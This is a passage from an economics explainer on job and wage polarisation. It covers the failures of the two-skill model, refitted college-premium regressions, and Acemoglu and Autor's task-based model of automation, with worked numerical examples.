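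Dwyer (2023), in *Job Polarization in the United States in the 21st Century*, takes a middle view, arguing that polarising pressure has continued in both the United States and Europe but that there have also been periods of upgrading.

Another reply came from Autor in *Work of the Past, Work of the Future* (2019), which looked separately at workers without college degrees. Suppose that over a generation, people without degrees fall from 80 to 60 percent of all workers, and people without degrees in low-wage occupations fall from 16 to 15 percent of all workers. Among people without degrees, low-wage work has then grown from 20 to 25 percent. Autor found this kind of change in the American data, and Hunt and Nunn confirm it. They accept that rising education may have hidden polarisation before 2002. But they doubt that this can be tested by holding education fixed in the calculations, because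 that assumes each extra graduate reduces the number of low-wage jobs by as much as today's differences between graduates and other workers would imply.

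## 2008 to 2011: why the two-skill model cannot produce polarisation

Hunt and Nunn's corrections change how many low-wage jobs the United States appears to have gained, but they do not affect the U-shaped growth of American wages between 1988 and 2008, because that pattern comes from workers' own pay. The two-skill model had just had its greatest success in Goldin and Katz's 2008 book, which tracked the college premium over ninety years. Acemoglu and Autor also thought highly of the model, but they listed several facts that it got wrong or did not address. Some contradict it at any plausible value of σ, and the others concern how badly the estimates for 1963 to 1987 fit the years that followed.

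### Better technology, lower pay

Low-skill workers in the two-skill model gain whenever graduates become more productive or more numerous, and the wage equations show by how much. If s is high-skill labour's share of all wages, then, in percent a year:

growth of low-skill wage = growth of A + (s/σ) × (growth of B/A + growth of H/L)

If s is 0.4 and σ is 1.6, s/σ is 0.25. The 1963–1987 estimates require B/A to grow by about 7 percent a year, and H/L grew by about 2 percent a year after 1980. Even if A never improved, the real wage of low-skill workers should have risen by 0.25 × 9, or 2.25 percent a year, which is about 29 log points between 1979 and 1992.

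Between 1979 and 1992, the real earnings of American men with only a high-school diploma fell by about 12 log points, and those of men without one fell by 20. Their pay recovered a little between 1993 and 2003 but never regained its 1980 level. For the two-skill model to reproduce the 12-point fall, A, the productivity of low-skill workers, would have to shrink by about 3 percent a year, leaving it a third lower in 1992 than in 1979. Economists call this technical regress, and it would be odd in a decade of heavy investment in computers.

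The fall does not prove that technology hurt these men. The shrinking minimum wage and the weakening of unions probably lowered their pay, and the model leaves both out because it assumes that pay follows productivity. But explaining even part of the fall by technology requires a model in which better technology can lower someone's wage. Nearly all estimates suggest that σ is above 1, and in that case better technology cannot lower anyone's wage in this model.

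### One price and three workers

Suppose a unit of low skill sells for $10 an hour and a unit of high skill for $20, and that each of three workers has some of both. The last two columns show how their pay changes if one of the prices rises by 10 percent.

| Worker | Low-skill units | High-skill units | Hourly pay | High-skill price rises 10% | Low-skill price rises 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
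| Cleaner | 1 | 0.1 | $12 | +1.7% | +8.3% |
| Clerk | 1 | 0.5 | $20 | +5.0% | +5.0% |
| Engineer | 0.5 | 1.75 | $40 | +8.8% | +1.3% |

The clerk gets the second-largest raise in both cases. Each worker's raise is an average of the two price changes, weighted by the share of their pay that comes from each skill. High skill accounts for a sixth of the cleaner's pay, half of the clerk's and seven-eighths of the engineer's. Since the clerk's share lies between the other two, the clerk's raise does too, whatever happens to the two prices. Changes in technology and in the supply of graduates both act through these prices, so no combination of them can leave the clerk behind both the cleaner and the engineer.

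The argument would fail if middle-paid workers had the smallest share of high skill. A machinist who earns $20 by supplying two units of low skill and none of high skill would gain nothing from a rise in the price of high skill, so the machinist's pay would fall relative to both the cleaner's and the engineer's.

In the usual version of the model, each worker supplies only one kind of labour. When the prices of the two kinds change slightly, wages at a given percentile grow by the average raise of the people who earn about that much, so growth there depends on the proportion who are graduates. Suppose graduates are 10 percent of workers around the 10th percentile, 25 percent around the median and 70 percent around the 90th. If the price of graduate labour rises by 20 log points and the other price does not change, wages at those three points rise by 2, 5 and 14 log points. For such a rise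 to lift wages at the bottom faster than in the middle, graduates would have to be more common among the lowest paid than at the median, and they are not.

The two-skill model could also fit polarisation if the amount of skill varied within each group and changed over time. If the worst-paid workers without degrees had become more skilled relative to other non-graduates, lower-tail inequality could have narrowed even while the price of graduate labour rose. But a suitable change in skills can produce any wage distribution, so assuming one explains little without evidence that it happened. The changes in age and schooling that surveys record should have widened lower-tail inequality.

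### A third group of workers

A more natural fix is to add a middle-skill group, M, with its own productivity. The model then has two relative wages, M to L and H to M, and produces wage polarisation if the middle group's productivity grows slowly enough.

It is less clear who these middle workers are, because the schooling recorded in the surveys does not separate them well from workers at the bottom. From the early 1990s, average pay moved largely in parallel for high-school dropouts, people with a high-school diploma and people with some college. A model that put dropouts at the bottom, the other two groups in the middle and four-year graduates at the top would therefore have pay at the bottom and in the middle growing at about the same rate. In the wage distribution, the bottom gained on the middle.

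Dividing workers by schooling helps more at the top. Men with exactly a four-year degree gained only 13 log points in real pay between 1979 and 2008, while the pay of people with postgraduate degrees rose steeply and almost continuously. A model that puts both groups in H, as substitutes at a fixed rate, does not capture this difference. In *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) still defend the race as an account of the twentieth century, but they accept that it needs additions to explain why the return to an extra year of education is now higher at higher levels of education.

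Adding more groups also does not solve the problem of real wages. As long as σ is above 1 and every group's productivity is growing, a model of this type still predicts that better technology raises everyone's pay, however many groups it has.

### Workers without occupations

High-skill and low-skill labour enter the production function directly, so the model has no occupations such as clerk or cleaner. It can be read as an economy with two jobs, one for each group, but then the share of workers in each job is the group's share of the workforce. A worker with a high-school diploma who moves from an assembly line to cleaning a hospital counts as one unit of low-skill labour before and after. Job polarisation consists largely of such moves, which the model cannot represent.

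In the two-skill model, a worker's occupation cannot affect pay, because a competitive market pays the same price for a skill wherever it is used. Acemoglu and Autor found, however, that occupation had become a better predictor of earnings. In *Multidimensional Human Capital and the Wage Structure*, Deming (2023) similarly criticises the model's category of high-skill labour, H, for treating an engineer and a nurse as the same kind of labour if both have degrees.

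Technology in the model can only multiply what a group of workers produces. A cash machine takes over part of a teller's work, but the model can only approximate this by making tellers more productive, which raises their pay. Acemoglu and Autor think technologies that replace skills are common, although they call the evidence "casual empiricism only".

Some versions, including Katz's, get closer by giving each kind of labour an explicit share in production:

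Y = [α(AL)^ρ + (1 − α)(BH)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A fall in α shifts production towards graduates and can lower the low-skill wage in absolute terms. Suppose there are 100 units of low-skill labour and 25 of high-skill labour, with σ equal to 2 and A and B equal to 1. When α falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the low-skill wage drops from 0.375 to 0.28 and the high-skill wage rises from 0.75 to 0.84. Total output also falls, from about 56 to 49. No employer would adopt a technology that did only this, so it must have some other effect that makes it worthwhile, but the formula does not show what that effect is or which workers it affects.

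### Twenty-five points predicted, twelve recorded

The model also failed to forecast the college premium, which it was built to explain. Acemoglu and Autor fitted its equation to 1963–1987 and ran it forward with the actual supply of graduates. The forecast did well until 1992, but between 1992 and 2008 the premium rose by 12 log points instead of the predicted 25.

The predicted rise of about 25 log points is the sum of two effects. The technology trend of 2.7 log points a year adds 43 points over sixteen years. Relative supply grew by about 1.9 percent a year, or 30 points in all. Multiplied by the supply coefficient of 0.612, this subtracts 19 points. With the same σ, a rise of 12 points would require a technology trend of 1.9 log points a year.

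The error kept growing. Deming cites a comparison in Autor's *How Long Has this Been Going on* (2017), in which the predicted rise from 1992 to 2012 is 30.4 log points and the actual rise is 11.6.

The next step is to fit the equation again with the later years included. Bowlus, Lochner and colleagues (2021), in *Wages, Skills, and Skill-Biased Technical Change*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2023, reproduced Acemoglu and Autor's regressions almost exactly and extended them to 2017:

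| Years | Shape of the technology trend | Trend (log points a year) | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–1987 | Straight line | 2.7 | 1.60 |
| 1963–2008 | Straight line | 1.6 | 2.96 |
| 1963–2008 | Straight line that bends in 1992 | 2.9, then 1.9 | 1.55 |
| 1963–2008 | Cubic curve | Varies | 1.79 |
| 1963–2017 | Cubic curve | Varies | 2.21 |
| 1988–2008 | Straight line | 0.2 | −3.51 |

Fitting a linear trend to 1963–2008 nearly doubles the estimate of σ. Relative supply grew by 4.4 percent a year until 1982 and by 1.9 percent a year after that. On the original estimates, a slowdown of that size should have made the premium grow 1.5 log points a year faster. After 1992 the premium grew by only about 0.75 log points a year, so its estimated sensitivity to supply falls by about half.

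A higher σ might be correct. Deming suggests firms need time to reorganise around a different mix of workers, which would make σ larger over decades than over a few years. He cites estimates of about 4 from returns to schooling across countries, and of 5 to 8 from the wage gains of migrants. But a higher σ does not correct the forecast, because it reduces how much supply lowers the premium. If σ were 4 and the trend still 2.7 log points a year, the predicted rise for 1992 to 2008 would be 36 log points instead of 25. All the improvement in the refitted equation comes from its slower trend.

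Letting the demand trend change slope in 1992 brings the estimate of σ back to its old value, but only by implying that demand for graduates grew more slowly while computers were spreading. This puzzled Autor, Katz and Kearney, and later Acemoglu and Autor. A trend that can change whenever the premium does will always fit, and Deming concludes that a more flexible trend fits the data better without explaining anything.

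The most damaging result is in the last row of the table, where fitting the equation to 1988–2008 alone gives a negative σ. This would mean that employers pay graduates more when there are more of them. Starting in 1980 makes the estimate even more negative. Relative supply grew at a nearly constant rate in these years, so the regression can barely separate the effect of supply from that of a steady trend. Only samples that include the change in supply growth around 1980 give a sensible σ, so the model's famous fit depends heavily on that one change.

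### Better graduates

Bowlus and colleagues think that much of the trouble lies in how economists measure skill. The standard method, which goes back to Katz and Murphy, adjusts for age, sex and schooling but assumes that a male graduate in his early thirties in 2000 supplied as much skill as one in the 1960s. If graduates have become more skilled relative to other workers, some of the rise in the college premium is a payment for more skill rather than a higher price for the same amount. In terms of the earlier equation:

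premium = ρ ln(B/A) + ρ ln Q − (1/σ) ln(H/L)

Q is the average skill of a college worker relative to a high-school worker with the same observed characteristics, and H/L is the standard measure of supply. Q enters the equation in the same way as technology, so in a regression that omits Q, growth in Q appears as growth in technology.

Bowlus and colleagues used older workers to separate price from skill. People build up skills early in their careers and have little reason to do so near retirement, so the skill of a generation in its fifties should be roughly constant. Suppose the median graduate in one generation earns $40 an hour at 52 and $41.20 at 53, after inflation. The price of high-skill labour has risen by 3 percent. If the average pay of all graduates, adjusted in the usual way, rose by 5 percent that year, the other 2 percentage points reflect an increase in graduates' skill. The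 researchers followed men in full-time work, aged 50 to 59 if they had degrees and 46 to 55 if they had only finished high school. They divided each group's total pay by its price to find how much skill it supplied.

The relative price of high skill rose modestly in the 1980s, fell from the mid-1990s and levelled off in the 2010s, while the standard premium kept climbing until the early 2000s. The premium rose by 23 log points between 1980 and 2000. The estimated contributions were about 20 points from technical change, 15 from rising relative skill and −12 from the growing supply of graduates.

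The college premium stopped rising around 1990 for workers with five years of experience, around 2000 for those with fifteen, and around 2010 for those with twenty-five. This would be expected if particular generations of graduates were better than those before them and kept that advantage throughout their careers. But Card and Lemieux's explanation, that those generations contained fewer graduates, predicts much the same sequence, so the timing is not enough to choose between the two explanations.

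With the new measures, σ also has the right sign in every period, but the estimates are imprecise. For 1988–2008, σ is 3.8, but the supply coefficient used to calculate it is only 1.3 times its standard error, so the data are also consistent with supply having no effect. The estimated slowdown in demand during the 1990s is smaller but remains.

To remove it, Bowlus and colleagues replaced the smooth trend in two ways. One version lets the level and growth of demand for graduates change at each recession, on the theory that firms reorganise when business is slack. It gives a σ of about 5.2 and puts the slowdown after 2001, with a recovery after the recession of 2008 and 2009. But it uses sixteen explanatory terms for 55 yearly observations, and the margin of error for σ runs from about 3 to 27.

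The other version keeps a linear trend but replaces the rest of the trend with spending on information technology as a share of GDP. It gives a σ of 5 to 6.5 and also shows no slowdown in the 1990s. This is an advance, since earlier equations contained no measure of technology. In the versions that fit best, however, more spending on computers lowers demand for graduates until that spending reaches about half a percent of GDP, and more spending on software raises demand only until it reaches about 1 percent. There is no obvious reason for either pattern.

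The slowdown also disappears when Bowlus and colleagues use these flexible trends with the old measures of wages and supply. The shape of the trend therefore removes the slowdown, and better measurement of skill contributes little.

Their price series depends on the assumption that people in their fifties neither gain nor lose skill. If computers made older graduates' knowledge obsolete, their pay would lag behind, and the method would estimate too low a price for high skill and attribute younger graduates' pay to higher quality. The same facts would then be evidence of skill-biased technical change favouring the young. Pedro Carneiro and Sokbae Lee used the pay of people who grew up in regions with different college attendance and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about quality. Deming reports their estimate that the falling average quality of graduates lowered the college premium by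 about 6 percentage points between 1960 and 2000. They measured only the effect of colleges admitting weaker students, which better teaching could have outweighed, but the disagreement shows how uncertain Q is.

If σ is about 5, the rise in B/A needed to explain the premium becomes more believable, falling from a fivefold increase in 24 years to roughly 50 percent in 54 years. The conflict with real wages is also smaller, because s/σ drops from 0.25 to about 0.08, and technology and supply together should then have raised low-skill wages by less than half a percent a year. But wages should still have risen, and those of less educated men fell by 12 to 20 log points.

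A better estimate of the relative price of skill cannot explain the U-shaped pattern, because the model still has only one such price. Bowlus and colleagues estimate that this price fell from the mid-1990s, which on its own should have narrowed wage gaps both above and below the median, but upper-tail inequality kept rising. Growing differences in skill among well-paid workers could account for that, but their paper studies only the average gap between two education groups. In their data, as in Katz and Murphy's, an office clerk who becomes a hospital cleaner supplies low-skill labour in both jobs.

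## 2011: a model with three skill groups and many tasks

The second half of Acemoglu and Autor's 2011 chapter sets out a model that separates workers' skills from the tasks they do, which is necessary to represent a clerk who becomes a cleaner. The model has three skill groups and a continuous range of tasks, and employers give each task to whoever does it most cheaply. Machines can also do the tasks, so better technology can take work away from people, which never happens in the two-skill model. The 2003 model of routine work already let computers replace clerks, but it did not include cleaners.

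### Tasks from 0 to 1

The model numbers tasks from 0 to 1 in order of complexity, so that mopping a floor might be task 0.1 and diagnosing an illness task 0.9. There are no gaps between the numbers (economists call this a continuum), so the boundary between two groups' work can shift by tiny amounts. Tasks combine into total output, Y, by the formula

Y = exp(∫₀¹ ln y(i) di)

where y(i) is the amount of task i that workers and machines perform. The consequence that matters here is that buyers spend the same amount on every task. If the price of a task halves, they use twice as much of it. A stretch that covers a fifth of the line therefore always receives a fifth of all spending.

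L, M and H are the numbers of low-skill, middle-skill and high-skill workers. Any group can attempt any task, and so can machines:

y(i) = A_L α_L(i) l(i) + A_M α_M(i) m(i) + A_H α_H(i) h(i) + A_K α_K(i) k(i)

In the first term, l(i) is the number of low-skill workers who do task i, α_L(i) measures how good they are at it, and A_L raises their productivity in every task, like A in the two-skill model. The other terms have the same form for middle-skill workers, high-skill workers and machines (K, for capital). Because the formula adds the terms, one kind of worker can fully replace another within a task, and the employer picks the cheapest.

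The key assumption concerns comparative advantage. The productivity of middle-skill workers relative to low-skill ones, α_M(i)/α_L(i), rises steadily along the line, and so does that of high-skill workers relative to middle-skill ones. Suppose the three groups earn $10, $15 and $22.50 an hour. The table gives made-up figures for how many units of a task one worker completes in an hour, and what each unit costs the employer:

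| Task | Low-skill | Middle-skill | High-skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mopping floors | 10 units, $1.00 each | 12 units, $1.25 each | 13 units, $1.73 each |
| Reconciling accounts | 4 units, $2.50 each | 10 units, $1.50 each | 14 units, $1.61 each |
| Diagnosing illnesses | 0.1 units, $100 each | 1 unit, $15 each | 5 units, $4.50 each |

High-skill workers are the most productive at every task, but using them for tasks such as mopping would be wasteful. Each group does the tasks in which its productivity relative to the other groups is high enough to justify its wage.

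Workers therefore divide the line into three blocks. Low-skill workers do every task from 0 up to a threshold I_L, middle-skill workers do the tasks between I_L and a higher threshold I_H, and high-skill workers do the rest. At each threshold the two neighbouring groups must cost the same, because otherwise employers would shift the task to the cheaper one. These are the no-arbitrage conditions:

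w_M/w_L = A_M α_M(I_L) / (A_L α_L(I_L))

w_H/w_M = A_H α_H(I_H) / (A_M α_M(I_H))

Here w_L, w_M and w_H are the groups' wages. The first condition means that if middle-skill workers earn 1.5 times as much as low-skill workers, they must be exactly 1.5 times as productive in the task at I_L. If I_L moves to a simpler task, where their productivity advantage is smaller, their wage relative to low-skill workers must fall.

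### From tasks to wages

Suppose that an economy of 100 workers produces $1,500 of output an hour. Thirty workers are low-skill, 50 are middle-skill and 20 are high-skill, and the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.7. Spending is even along the line, so a fifth of it, $300, goes to the tasks of the low-skill workers, who get $10 each. Half of it, $750, goes to the middle group, at $15 each. The other $450 goes to the high-skill workers, at $22.50 each. In general:

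w_M/w_L = ((I_H − I_L)/I_L) × (L/M)

w_H/w_M = ((1 − I_H)/(I_H − I_L)) × (M/H)

A group's relative pay depends on its share of the line of tasks and on how many workers are in the group. In the example, L, M and H are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 of the workforce, and both pay ratios are 1.5.

Now suppose that five more graduates arrive, so that there are 25. If the thresholds did not move, w_H/w_M would fall by a fifth, to 1.2. But graduates would then be cheaper than middle-skill workers for tasks just below 0.7, so employers would give them some of those tasks, and their relative pay would fall by less. If the two groups are very alike near the threshold, many tasks change hands and relative pay hardly changes. The two-skill model represents this whole response with one fixed number, σ. As middle-skill workers lose tasks to graduates, they take over some of the low-skill group's tasks, so the new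 graduates also put some pressure on low-skill workers, with whom they never compete directly.

### Machines take a slice of the middle

Whether a machine takes over a task depends on wages as well as engineering. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, gives the example of Nissan, which used many robots to build cars in Japan but far fewer in India, where wages were about a tenth of those in Japan.

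Acemoglu and Autor suppose that machines become cheaper than people for some of the middle group's tasks. They choose the middle group because its workers did most of the routine work that computers do well. In the example, these tasks take up a tenth of the whole line, from 0.4 to 0.5. Ten of the 50 middle-skill workers used to do them and must now find other tasks.

If the thresholds do not move, all 50 middle-skill workers share 0.4 of the line instead of 0.5. Their wage relative to the low-skill group falls from 1.5 to (0.4/0.2) × (0.3/0.5) = 1.2, and the high-skill wage relative to the middle-skill wage rises from 1.5 to (0.3/0.4) × (0.5/0.2) = 1.875.

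Middle-skill workers are 1.5 times as productive as low-skill workers in task 0.2 but now cost only 1.2 times as much, so employers would give them that task and some simpler ones. High-skill workers are 1.5 times as productive as middle-skill workers in task 0.7 but now cost 1.875 times as much, so the middle group would gain tasks there too. If the thresholds settled at 0.18 and 0.71, values chosen for illustration, the middle group would have 0.43 of the line, w_M/w_L would recover to about 1.43, and w_H/w_M would fall to about 1.69.

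The middle group's relative wage cannot fully recover. The lower threshold has moved to a simpler task, where the middle group's lead over low-skill workers is less than 1.5, so w_M/w_L ends up below 1.5. The upper threshold has moved to a harder task, where the high-skill group's lead over the middle group is more than 1.5, so w_H/w_M ends up above 1.5. The same reasoning holds for any set of numbers, so machines that take over middle tasks always lower the middle wage relative to the other two.

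Jobs polarise as well. The 50 middle-skill workers spread evenly over their 0.43 of the line, so about 2.3 of them now do tasks that low-skill workers used to do, and about 1.2 do former high-skill tasks. Employment in the tasks originally done by low-, middle- and high-skill workers goes from 30, 50 and 20 to roughly 32, 47 and 21.

Whether the top gains on the bottom depends on which neighbour gives up more ground:

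w_H/w_L = ((1 − I_H)/I_L) × (L/H)

In the example this ratio rises from 2.25 to about 2.42, because low-skill workers lose a tenth of their tasks while high-skill workers lose only a thirtieth of theirs. Acemoglu and Autor state the condition in terms of how quickly comparative advantage changes near each threshold. The top gains on the bottom if

|β_L′(I_L) × I_L| < |β_H′(I_H) × (1 − I_H)|

where β_L is ln(α_L/α_M), β_H is ln(α_M/α_H), and the dash marks the slope. A small slope means that two groups are near-substitutes around the threshold. The illustrative thresholds imply about 0.45 on the left and 3.5 on the right, so in this economy middle-skill workers resemble low-skill workers far more than they resemble high-skill ones.

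Acemoglu and Autor think this also describes the American economy. After 1980, many workers with a high-school diploma or some college moved from clerical and production jobs into service jobs. This is reasonable evidence about where displaced workers went, but weaker evidence about how productive they could have been elsewhere, since a clerk without a degree may be unable to get a professional job for reasons other than ability.

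### When real wages fall

Relative wages don't show whether anyone is worse off than before. That depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the people they replaced. With the thresholds at 0.18 and 0.71, hourly wages in the example come out roughly as follows, after allowing for the change in prices:

| | Low-skill | Middle-skill | High-skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before machines | $10.00 | $15.00 | $22.50 |
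| Machines 10% cheaper | $10.09 | $14.47 | $24.39 |
| Machines 30% cheaper | $10.38 | $14.88 | $25.08 |
| Machines 50% cheaper | $10.77 | $15.44 | $26.04 |

Total pay rises in every row, because competition passes the whole saving on to workers. But when machines are only 10 percent cheaper than the middle-skill workers they replace, total pay rises by less than 1 percent and those workers lose 3.6 percent. In this example, they break even when machines cost about 35 percent less than they did. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers hurt the people they replace the most, because they take over the same tasks but save very little.

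Autor describes three effects on the middle wage. More people now share each of the remaining tasks, which lowers it. Some of those people are not doing the tasks they are best at, which lowers it further. But cheap machine work makes every other task more valuable, including the ones the middle group still does. Autor considers a fall in real pay possible, "perhaps even likely", in realistic cases.

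Low-skill workers can lose too, even if machines do none of their tasks, because middle-skill workers can take over some of those tasks. Suppose that middle-skill workers are 1.5 times as productive as low-skill workers in all tasks around 0.2, and that high-skill workers keep all of their tasks. The lower threshold then moves to about 0.17 in equilibrium. With machines 10 percent cheaper, low-skill pay falls to about $9.61 and middle-skill pay to $14.42, while high-skill pay rises to $25.23.

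A technology can lower a group's pay even if it replaces nobody directly. Suppose that only low-skill workers can do the tasks up to 0.2, that they can do no others, and that high-skill workers are 1.5 times as productive as middle-skill workers in every task above 0.2. Start again from wages of $10, $15 and $22.50, and let new software make high-skill workers 10 percent more productive at every task. High-skill workers take over the tasks between about 0.68 and 0.7 from middle-skill workers, who cannot move into the low-skill tasks. High-skill pay rises to about $24.57 and low-skill pay to $10.30, but middle-skill pay falls to $14.89. In the two-skill model, the same improvement would have raised everyone's wage.

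The model can reproduce the fall in real pay of less educated American men without assuming that workers became worse at their jobs. It does not establish that pay fell for this reason, since the outcome depends on costs and productivities that nobody has measured directly.

### The two-skill model as a special case

The older model is still in there. Remove the middle group and the machines, and suppose that low-skill workers can do only the tasks below some fixed point b, while high-skill workers can do only the tasks above it. No task can then change hands. If one also lets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, η, differ from 1, as Autor does in writing out the general version, output becomes

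Y = [b^(1/η) × (A_L L)^ρ + (1 − b)^(1/η) × (A_H H)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (η − 1)/η

This is the two-skill production function with η in place of σ and an explicit share for each group, much like Katz's version. In Katz's version the low-skill share could fall for no stated reason, and total output fell with it. Here the share is the proportion of tasks that low-skill workers do. It shrinks when someone or something else can do some of those tasks more cheaply, and that raises output.

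### The pay for a task and the pay of a worker

In the worked example, a low-skill worker did task 0.19 for $10 an hour before the machines arrived. Afterwards, in the case where machines are 10 percent cheaper, a middle-skill worker does it for $14.47. Pay for the task has risen by 45 percent, but the worker now doing it earns less than before. Pay for task 0.705 has fallen from $22.50 to $14.47, although high-skill workers as a group have had a raise.

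A researcher who compared pay by task would therefore conclude that simple work had become much better paid, and might miss that the middle-skill group had lost. A job's pay is a poor guide to how its former holders have fared, because the workers who do a task change along with its pay and because average skill changed in the German records.

Acemoglu and Autor also consider an extension in which each worker has some amount of low, middle and high skill and uses whichever earns the most. Suppose a worker can supply either one unit of middle skill or 1.45 units of low skill. Before the machines are introduced, this worker can earn $15 from middle-skill work or $14.50 from low-skill work. Afterwards, middle-skill work pays $14.47 and low-skill work pays $14.63, so the worker switches and earns 37 cents less than before. Autor gives the example of a skilled production worker who takes a job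 in food service after their plant closes, and who is probably using different skills as well as doing different tasks. Job polarisation is stronger in this version, because a fall in the middle wage also reduces the supply of middle-skill labour.

### Other ways to lose a task

The chapter finds the same effects when foreign workers take over tasks as when machines do. If companies can move the tasks from 0.4 to 0.5 to a country where wages are low enough, the thresholds shift in the same directions and the middle wage falls relative to the other two. Acemoglu and Autor see this as an advantage, since domestic workers, machines and foreign workers all compete to supply tasks and the model can treat them alike. It also means that we can't tell from a falling middle wage whether, for example, bookkeeping went to software or to an office abroad.

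More skilled workers can also take over middle tasks. Acemoglu and Autor consider a technology that makes high-skill workers more productive mainly at tasks just below I_H. For example, a manager who used to dictate letters to a secretary might now type them on a word processor, so the secretary loses the task even though no machine does it alone.

The model so far takes new technology as given. Under directed technical change, an idea Acemoglu developed in papers from 1998 and 2002, inventors respond to the skills of the workforce. When graduates become more plentiful, tools for graduates have more potential users, so companies develop more of them, and demand for graduates rises. The two sides of Tinbergen's race between education and technology are therefore partly linked, since more education leads to technology that raises the demand for it. If graduates and other workers are close enough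 substitutes, the new technology can even leave the college premium higher than it was before the number of graduates rose. This might help explain why demand for graduates accelerated in the 1980s, after the large graduating classes of the 1970s, although one episode is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Why the middle?

Acemoglu and Autor assumed that machines would take middle tasks, on the argument that routine work is easy to program and mostly middle-skill, but their model does not imply this. Acemoglu and Loebbing's *Automation and Polarization* (2026) derives the result from a model with a continuous range of skill instead of three groups, where each task goes to workers or machines, whichever costs less.

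Their explanation is that replacing low-skill workers is less profitable because their wages are low. In the table of tasks above, suppose a machine could either mop floors or reconcile accounts for $1.10 a unit. It would replace the middle-skill bookkeeper, who costs $1.50 a unit, but not the cleaner, who costs $1.00. If cleaners' pay rose to $12 an hour, mopping by hand would cost $1.20 a unit and the machine would replace the cleaner too. Acemoglu and Loebbing find that a high enough minimum wage, or a shortage of low-skill workers, makes automation more likely to start with low-skill work. They present this as complementing the routine-work explanation, since low wages and machines' weakness at mopping could each protect cleaners' jobs.

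The lowest-skilled workers lose this partial protection as machines get cheaper. At 95 cents a unit, the machine in the example replaces both workers. In the full model, automation spreads outwards from the middle until it takes over all the simplest tasks at once. Polarisation then reverses, and the lowest-skilled workers lose the most. The three-group model can describe each stage separately but cannot show when one ends and the next begins.

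In the three-group version, everyone in the middle takes the same percentage wage cut. With a continuous range of skill, the workers closest to the automated tasks lose most relative to others, and the effect fades for workers further above or below them in skill.

Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of the study of automatic control, wrote in 1950 that labour competing with automatic machines would have to accept the conditions of slave labour. Acemoglu and Loebbing show that this holds for workers whose strengths and weaknesses across tasks closely match the machine's. If such workers exist, automation always lowers their real wage. For everyone else, the effect on wages depends on the balance between lost tasks and higher productivity, and it improves as machines get cheaper. In the example's wage table, the middle group likewise loses at first and gains once machines cost half as much.

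They also fitted their model to American wages in 1980 and to estimates of how automation affected different groups between 1980 and 2016. In the fitted model, a second, equal fall in machine costs would raise inequality more than the first did, because it would reach further down the wage distribution. The estimates come from Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's research on task displacement, so the good fit is not separate evidence that automation had those effects.

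### What the model takes for granted

Everyone in the model has a job. When machines take over the work of ten people, those ten move immediately to other tasks, and the whole adjustment happens through wages. In practice, some would spend months unemployed or stop looking for work, and a model like this leaves out those losses.

Markets are also competitive, so pay equals the value of what a worker produces. The 2011 model has no unions or minimum wage, so it leaves out the fall in the minimum wage's real value during the 1980s. Acemoglu and Loebbing later add a minimum wage. If assembly workers' pay included a union premium, losing the job costs them more than the model predicts.

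Each group has one wage, which Autor calls the "law of one price" for skill. In the example, all 50 middle-skill workers earn $14.47, whether they stay in their old tasks or move to simpler ones. A bookkeeper who loses a job and becomes a receptionist takes no larger pay cut than one who stays, because workers would move between tasks until any difference in pay disappeared. The model therefore cannot explain growing differences in pay among similar workers, which account for much of the rise in American inequality. The extension in which people choose among their skills allows some variety in pay, but each skill still has a single price.

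The example also assumes, for simplicity, that spending is equal on every task. If buyers find it hard to replace one task with another, so that η is below 1, they spend a smaller share of their money on automated tasks once those become cheap, and a larger share on the tasks people still do. Workers as a whole nevertheless gain less than in the example, because buyers increase their use of cheap machine work by less and output rises by less. The middle group also falls further behind the other two, because prices drop more sharply in the tasks its workers crowd into.

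The model can fit very different decades. In the 1980s, low-paid work lost ground in both pay and employment, and Acemoglu and Autor attribute this to technology that favoured the high-skill group over the middle and the middle over the low. In the 2000s, low-paid service jobs grew faster, which they attribute to middle-skill workers losing their tasks and moving into lower-paid work. Both explanations are possible, but a model with two movable thresholds can match almost any change in two relative wages, so fitting the wage data after the fact is a weak test of the model.

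### A first regression

To test the model, a researcher has to know which workers had a comparative advantage in the tasks that machines took over. This is hard to learn by asking people about their tasks. Autor and Michael Handel asked workers in a 2008 American survey how much of their working day they spent on short, repetitive tasks. Cooks, cleaners and security guards reported about as much as clerks did, and transport workers reported much more. A delivery driver finds the work repetitive, even though no computer could do it in 2008.

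Job descriptions in O*NET, the American occupational database, leave researchers a lot of freedom to choose the scales that suit them, because the 2009 release had 400 rating scales for about 1,000 occupations. It's also hard to see what single quantity one of these scales could be measuring, since it ranks working out why a client is unhappy below evaluating the performance of a computer system.

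Acemoglu and Autor avoided both by using people's jobs from before the computer era. They sorted workers into groups by sex, education, age and region, and recorded what share of each group in 1959 worked in abstract jobs (their term for professional, managerial and similar work), in routine jobs, and in manual or service jobs. They took these shares as a rough sign of what each group was relatively good at. Then they estimated how well the shares predicted the growth of the group's average log wage in each decade up to 2007:

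wage growth = decade effect + a × abstract share + s × service share + allowances for education, age and region

The coefficients a and s can differ from one decade to the next. Routine jobs are the comparison group, so the decade effect reflects the wage growth of a group that was entirely in routine work. If a were 0.10 and s were 0.05, wages would grow 5 log points more over the decade for a group with 70 percent of its members in abstract jobs and 10 percent in service jobs than for one with 10 percent in abstract jobs and 30 percent in service jobs. The task model predicts that a and s rise over time while the decade effect falls.

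This design follows from the point about task 0.19. It tracks a fixed kind of person through whatever work they do later, and ignores what any particular job pays. As the theory requires, a group that worked mostly in factories in 1959 stays in the "routine" column even if most of its members are cooks by 2000.

Acemoglu and Autor call the exercise preliminary. The estimates broadly match the model's predictions, but one of the results for women does not fit. That may reflect a weakness in the method, since women's jobs in 1959 are a doubtful guide to their comparative advantage. Employers kept women out of many professions, so a woman who would have made a good engineer was quite likely to work as a typist. A group of such women would count as specialised in routine work and then do well as those barriers fell, for reasons unrelated to computers.

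The results for men need caution too. Groups that mostly held routine jobs in 1959 often also had strong unions and the most exposure to import competition. The task model predicts slower wage growth for these groups, but weakening unions or factories moving abroad could also explain it. The regression contains no measure of machines or computers that could tell these explanations apart.

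## From 2013: does the loss of routine work explain wages?

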